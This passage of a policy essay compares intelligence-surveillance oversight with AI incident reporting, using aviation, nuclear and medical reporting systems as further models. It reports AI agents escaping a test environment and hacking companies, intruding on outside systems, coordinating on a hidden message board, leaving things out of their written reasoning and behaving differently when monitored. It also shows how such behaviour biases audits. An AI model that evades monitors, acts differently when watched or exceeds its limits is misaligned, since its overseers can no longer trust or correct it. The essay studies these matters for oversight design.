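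Outsiders also can't see an event that stays inside the company. Nobody at Hugging Face could have reported the message board that OpenAI's agents had set up in May. For events like this, a regulator is in much the same position as the surveillance court and needs an independent check on the logs just as much.

For incidents that reach the outside world, regulators can do better than the court because they can compare separate sources. Wei and Heim (2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They describe a study which estimated that 91 per cent of commercial aircraft collisions with birds and other animals reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff provided 7 per cent of all reports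 and added details to another 7 per cent. If companies reported unexplained intrusions to the office that receives AI developers' reports, that office could estimate how many incidents the developers had missed.

Developers cannot report some AI incidents, because a company has no logs of what its model does once someone downloads it and runs it at home. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this result in arguing for independent reporting that covers more than the largest companies. The surveillance record is of little help here, since it concerns a few agencies that run their own systems.

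### Profit, rivals and lawsuits

Several causes of the agencies' bad reports have already appeared at developers. At both OpenAI and the NSA, decision-makers did not learn facts that some staff knew, and both Anthropic and the NSA gave inaccurate accounts of their own safeguards. O'Keefe and Winter add that Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. Three developers were affected in one year, so a bad culture at a single firm is unlikely to be the explanation.

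A sceptic can answer that companies have different motives. An agency won't go bankrupt if it reports a violation, and it has no competitor that might gain from the news. A developer may lose customers, and it may hesitate to describe a failure in detail if doing so reveals how it trains its models. Wei and Heim think competition in AI may discourage voluntary reports for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share some safety information, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

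Most of the agencies' failures seem to have been honest mistakes, though, such as the false description of the alert list and the FBI's typing errors. Such mistakes can occur in any large organisation whose systems few people fully understand. A regulator should therefore expect them from AI developers too, whatever effect profit has.

The difference in motives matters more for deliberate evasion, and the published surveillance record contains few proven cases of it. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded when the American safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that the defects existed, gave misleading answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had raised. The surveillance cases may therefore make AI regulators too optimistic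 about developers' honesty, and a vague rule about what must be reported is probably more dangerous when it applies to a company than when it applies to an agency.

Lawsuits partly make up for this. People harmed by a developer can sue and demand its internal records, while surveillance cases seldom reach that stage. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, and Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. An opposing lawyer with access to a developer's emails may therefore one day challenge its false statements, which makes one-sided hearings a less severe problem for AI than for surveillance.

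That check usually comes years late, and companies can often keep what it uncovers private. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to avoid disclosing dangerous products. They also cite research suggesting that firms may write less down if they fear that a plaintiff will read it. An intelligence agency has less reason to limit its records in this way, since few plaintiffs see its files. Rules on which records to keep therefore matter even more for developers than they did for the NSA.

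### No court and fewer rules

Much of the surveillance court's power came from its ability to withhold approval. American AI regulators have no approval to withhold, so the lesson that patient pressure from a judge can improve an agency's conduct does not carry over unless legislators create an approval requirement.

The lack of detailed rules also makes violations harder to define. An FBI query either meets a written standard or fails it, but much of what an AI agent does in a test breaks no law. Developers have started to write their own standards. In *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Wheatley (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced its own reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents.

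One proposal would turn a developer's own claims about a system into the rules. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

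Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur find and exploit a serious software flaw, and an untrained user then does so with the model's help. The developer would have to report this even if the user attacked nobody, because the claim now looks doubtful. The surveillance court's Rule 13 similarly requires the government to correct a false statement of fact.

Ortega's definition doesn't require anyone to list every dangerous event in advance, but it gives developers a reason to make vague claims that no event could weaken. An independent reviewer would have to reject such claims. The proposal also covers only systems already released to the public, so it would have missed the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Ortega accepts that a developer could in principle write a case covering internal use.

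Reporting duties can change how companies behave even if nobody has to approve their work first. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Complaints are an indirect measure, but this is some evidence that a duty to report can work without a court like Collyer's, provided that its definition of what must be reported has no such loophole.

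Auditing does not need a court either, but it runs into a problem of scale. The Justice Department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 FBI queries in a year. When Anthropic searched for further intrusions, it had 481 million transcripts to cover, about 53,000 times as many. No office could read them all, so a human auditor would have to take a sample. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 transcripts at random and finds no violation. If one transcript in a thousand contained a violation, the chance of such a clean sample would be

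0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. But one in a thousand of 481 million transcripts is 481,000, and Anthropic was looking for a handful of intrusions. Random samples work well for frequent errors like the FBI's improper queries of 2021. To find rare and serious events, a developer also needs automated searches, and someone independent has to test whether those searches work.

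### When the system is also an actor

Unlike an NSA database, an AI agent can do things that nobody told it to do and could try to mislead an auditor. It may also produce much of the record that investigators later read. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance on incidents reflects this difference. The computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

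The better comparison is therefore between an AI agent and an analyst. Analysts also behave differently when they expect someone to check, and at least one FBI employee falsely labelled a query to avoid writing a justification. The agencies' best protection was the search system's automatic log, because an analyst could mislabel a query but could not stop the system from logging it. Developers can keep automatic logs too.

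The comparison between analysts and AI models has limits. Agencies could count on most staff to fear dismissal or prosecution, but it is unclear what would similarly deter a model. One model can also run as thousands of agents at once, so a single bad tendency may appear in all of them.

Investigators are also losing some of the evidence they have relied on. Many developers have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. In December they reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

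Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving specific things out of their written reasoning when told to. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The institute still considers monitoring useful. Its researchers told the models what to omit, so the tests don't show how often a model would hide something without being asked.

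These changes affect two parts of the surveillance model. The first is the audit. Suppose an AI model breaks its limits in one of every 100 runs when it detects no sign that it will be checked, and in one of every 1,000 when it does detect one. An auditor who reads only the second kind of run will report a tenth of the true rate for the first kind. Reading more of the same runs will not help, because the sample is biased. Auditors should therefore include runs in which the model detected no sign that it would be checked. Advance notice weakened the Justice Department's reviews of FBI applications in a similar way.

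In January 2009, government lawyers learned how the NSA's alert list really worked by asking an employee. A developer can't rely on a model's answer to a similar question, and the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute. Investigators therefore have more reason to rely on network records, which an agent does not write and ideally cannot change.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the ability to understand what happened after an incident as increasingly critical to safety. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the developers moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The surveillance lesson about checking the underlying records therefore applies more strongly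 to AI, but only if someone creates useful records to check.

### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Aviation oversight is another possible model. At a conference in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as examples to copy. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) quotes him as saying that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology".

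Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They excluded thirteen others, including defence, because they wanted industries whose reporting systems were public, were well documented and took reports from at least two kinds of people. Intelligence oversight would have had trouble meeting those conditions.

| System | Who can report | Can the recipient punish or restrict? | What outsiders can read |
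|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | The government | Yes | Redacted opinions, sometimes years later |
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | No | Reports without names |
| US nuclear regulator | Mainly plant operators, who must report | Yes | Most event reports |
| US medicines regulator | Manufacturers, health workers and patients | Yes | A public database |

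NASA, which cannot punish anyone for what they report, has received more than two million aviation reports since the 1970s. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems usually aim either to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible, and that few do both well, because fear of punishment discourages the reports needed for learning. The surveillance court tries to do both with the same notice. Intelligence oversight also has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates accidents routinely but does not regulate airlines. The inspector general's study of the Carter Page applications was similarly thorough, but it happened only because of a national scandal.

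The aviation model is hard to copy. American railways tried, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. The FAA also runs some of its programmes with trade unions, which AI companies mostly lack. A regulator that works as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might end up serving their interests. Even in aviation, safety advocates complain that national agencies have released too few accident reports, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026).

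Nuclear power is closer to intelligence oversight, because a few organisations run dangerous systems under licence and must report to a regulator that can restrict them. But the American regulator also keeps its own inspectors at the plants, which would be much better than relying on a court that never sees the logs. Nuclear operators also learn from one another across borders through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs a national system before it can join the one for power plants, and the national system passes on only the lessons that apply elsewhere.

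The surveillance agencies seem to have had nothing as regular, which may be one reason the FBI was slow to change the kind of search default that Collyer had criticised at the NSA. AI developers also need to learn from one another's incidents, since other companies found undisclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI described one. But a developer that shares such lessons might help a direct rival, whereas a nuclear plant rarely loses business by helping another plant avoid an accident.

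Medicine collects reports from people who saw the harm, including patients and their families. A rule requiring reports only when someone is harmed would have missed most of the safety incidents reported in one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, where 82 per cent harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. The surveillance court hears about harmless violations but gets almost no reports from the people affected. AI regulators could collect both reports of harmless incidents and reports from affected people.

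Incident disclosure by AI developers should not rely on goodwill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who must report by law, supply about 90 per cent of the reports in the American medicines regulator's main database. CSET recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This would suit AI better than the surveillance court's single channel, because more people can notice when an AI system goes wrong.

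None of these industries has much experience with equipment that reacts to inspection or explains its own failures, as an AI system might. An aircraft, for example, flies the same way whether or not its flight recorder is running. Intelligence oversight is the closer model for this problem because it has dealt with analysts who concealed searches and mislabelled queries. Its most useful tools here are automatic logs and unannounced audits.
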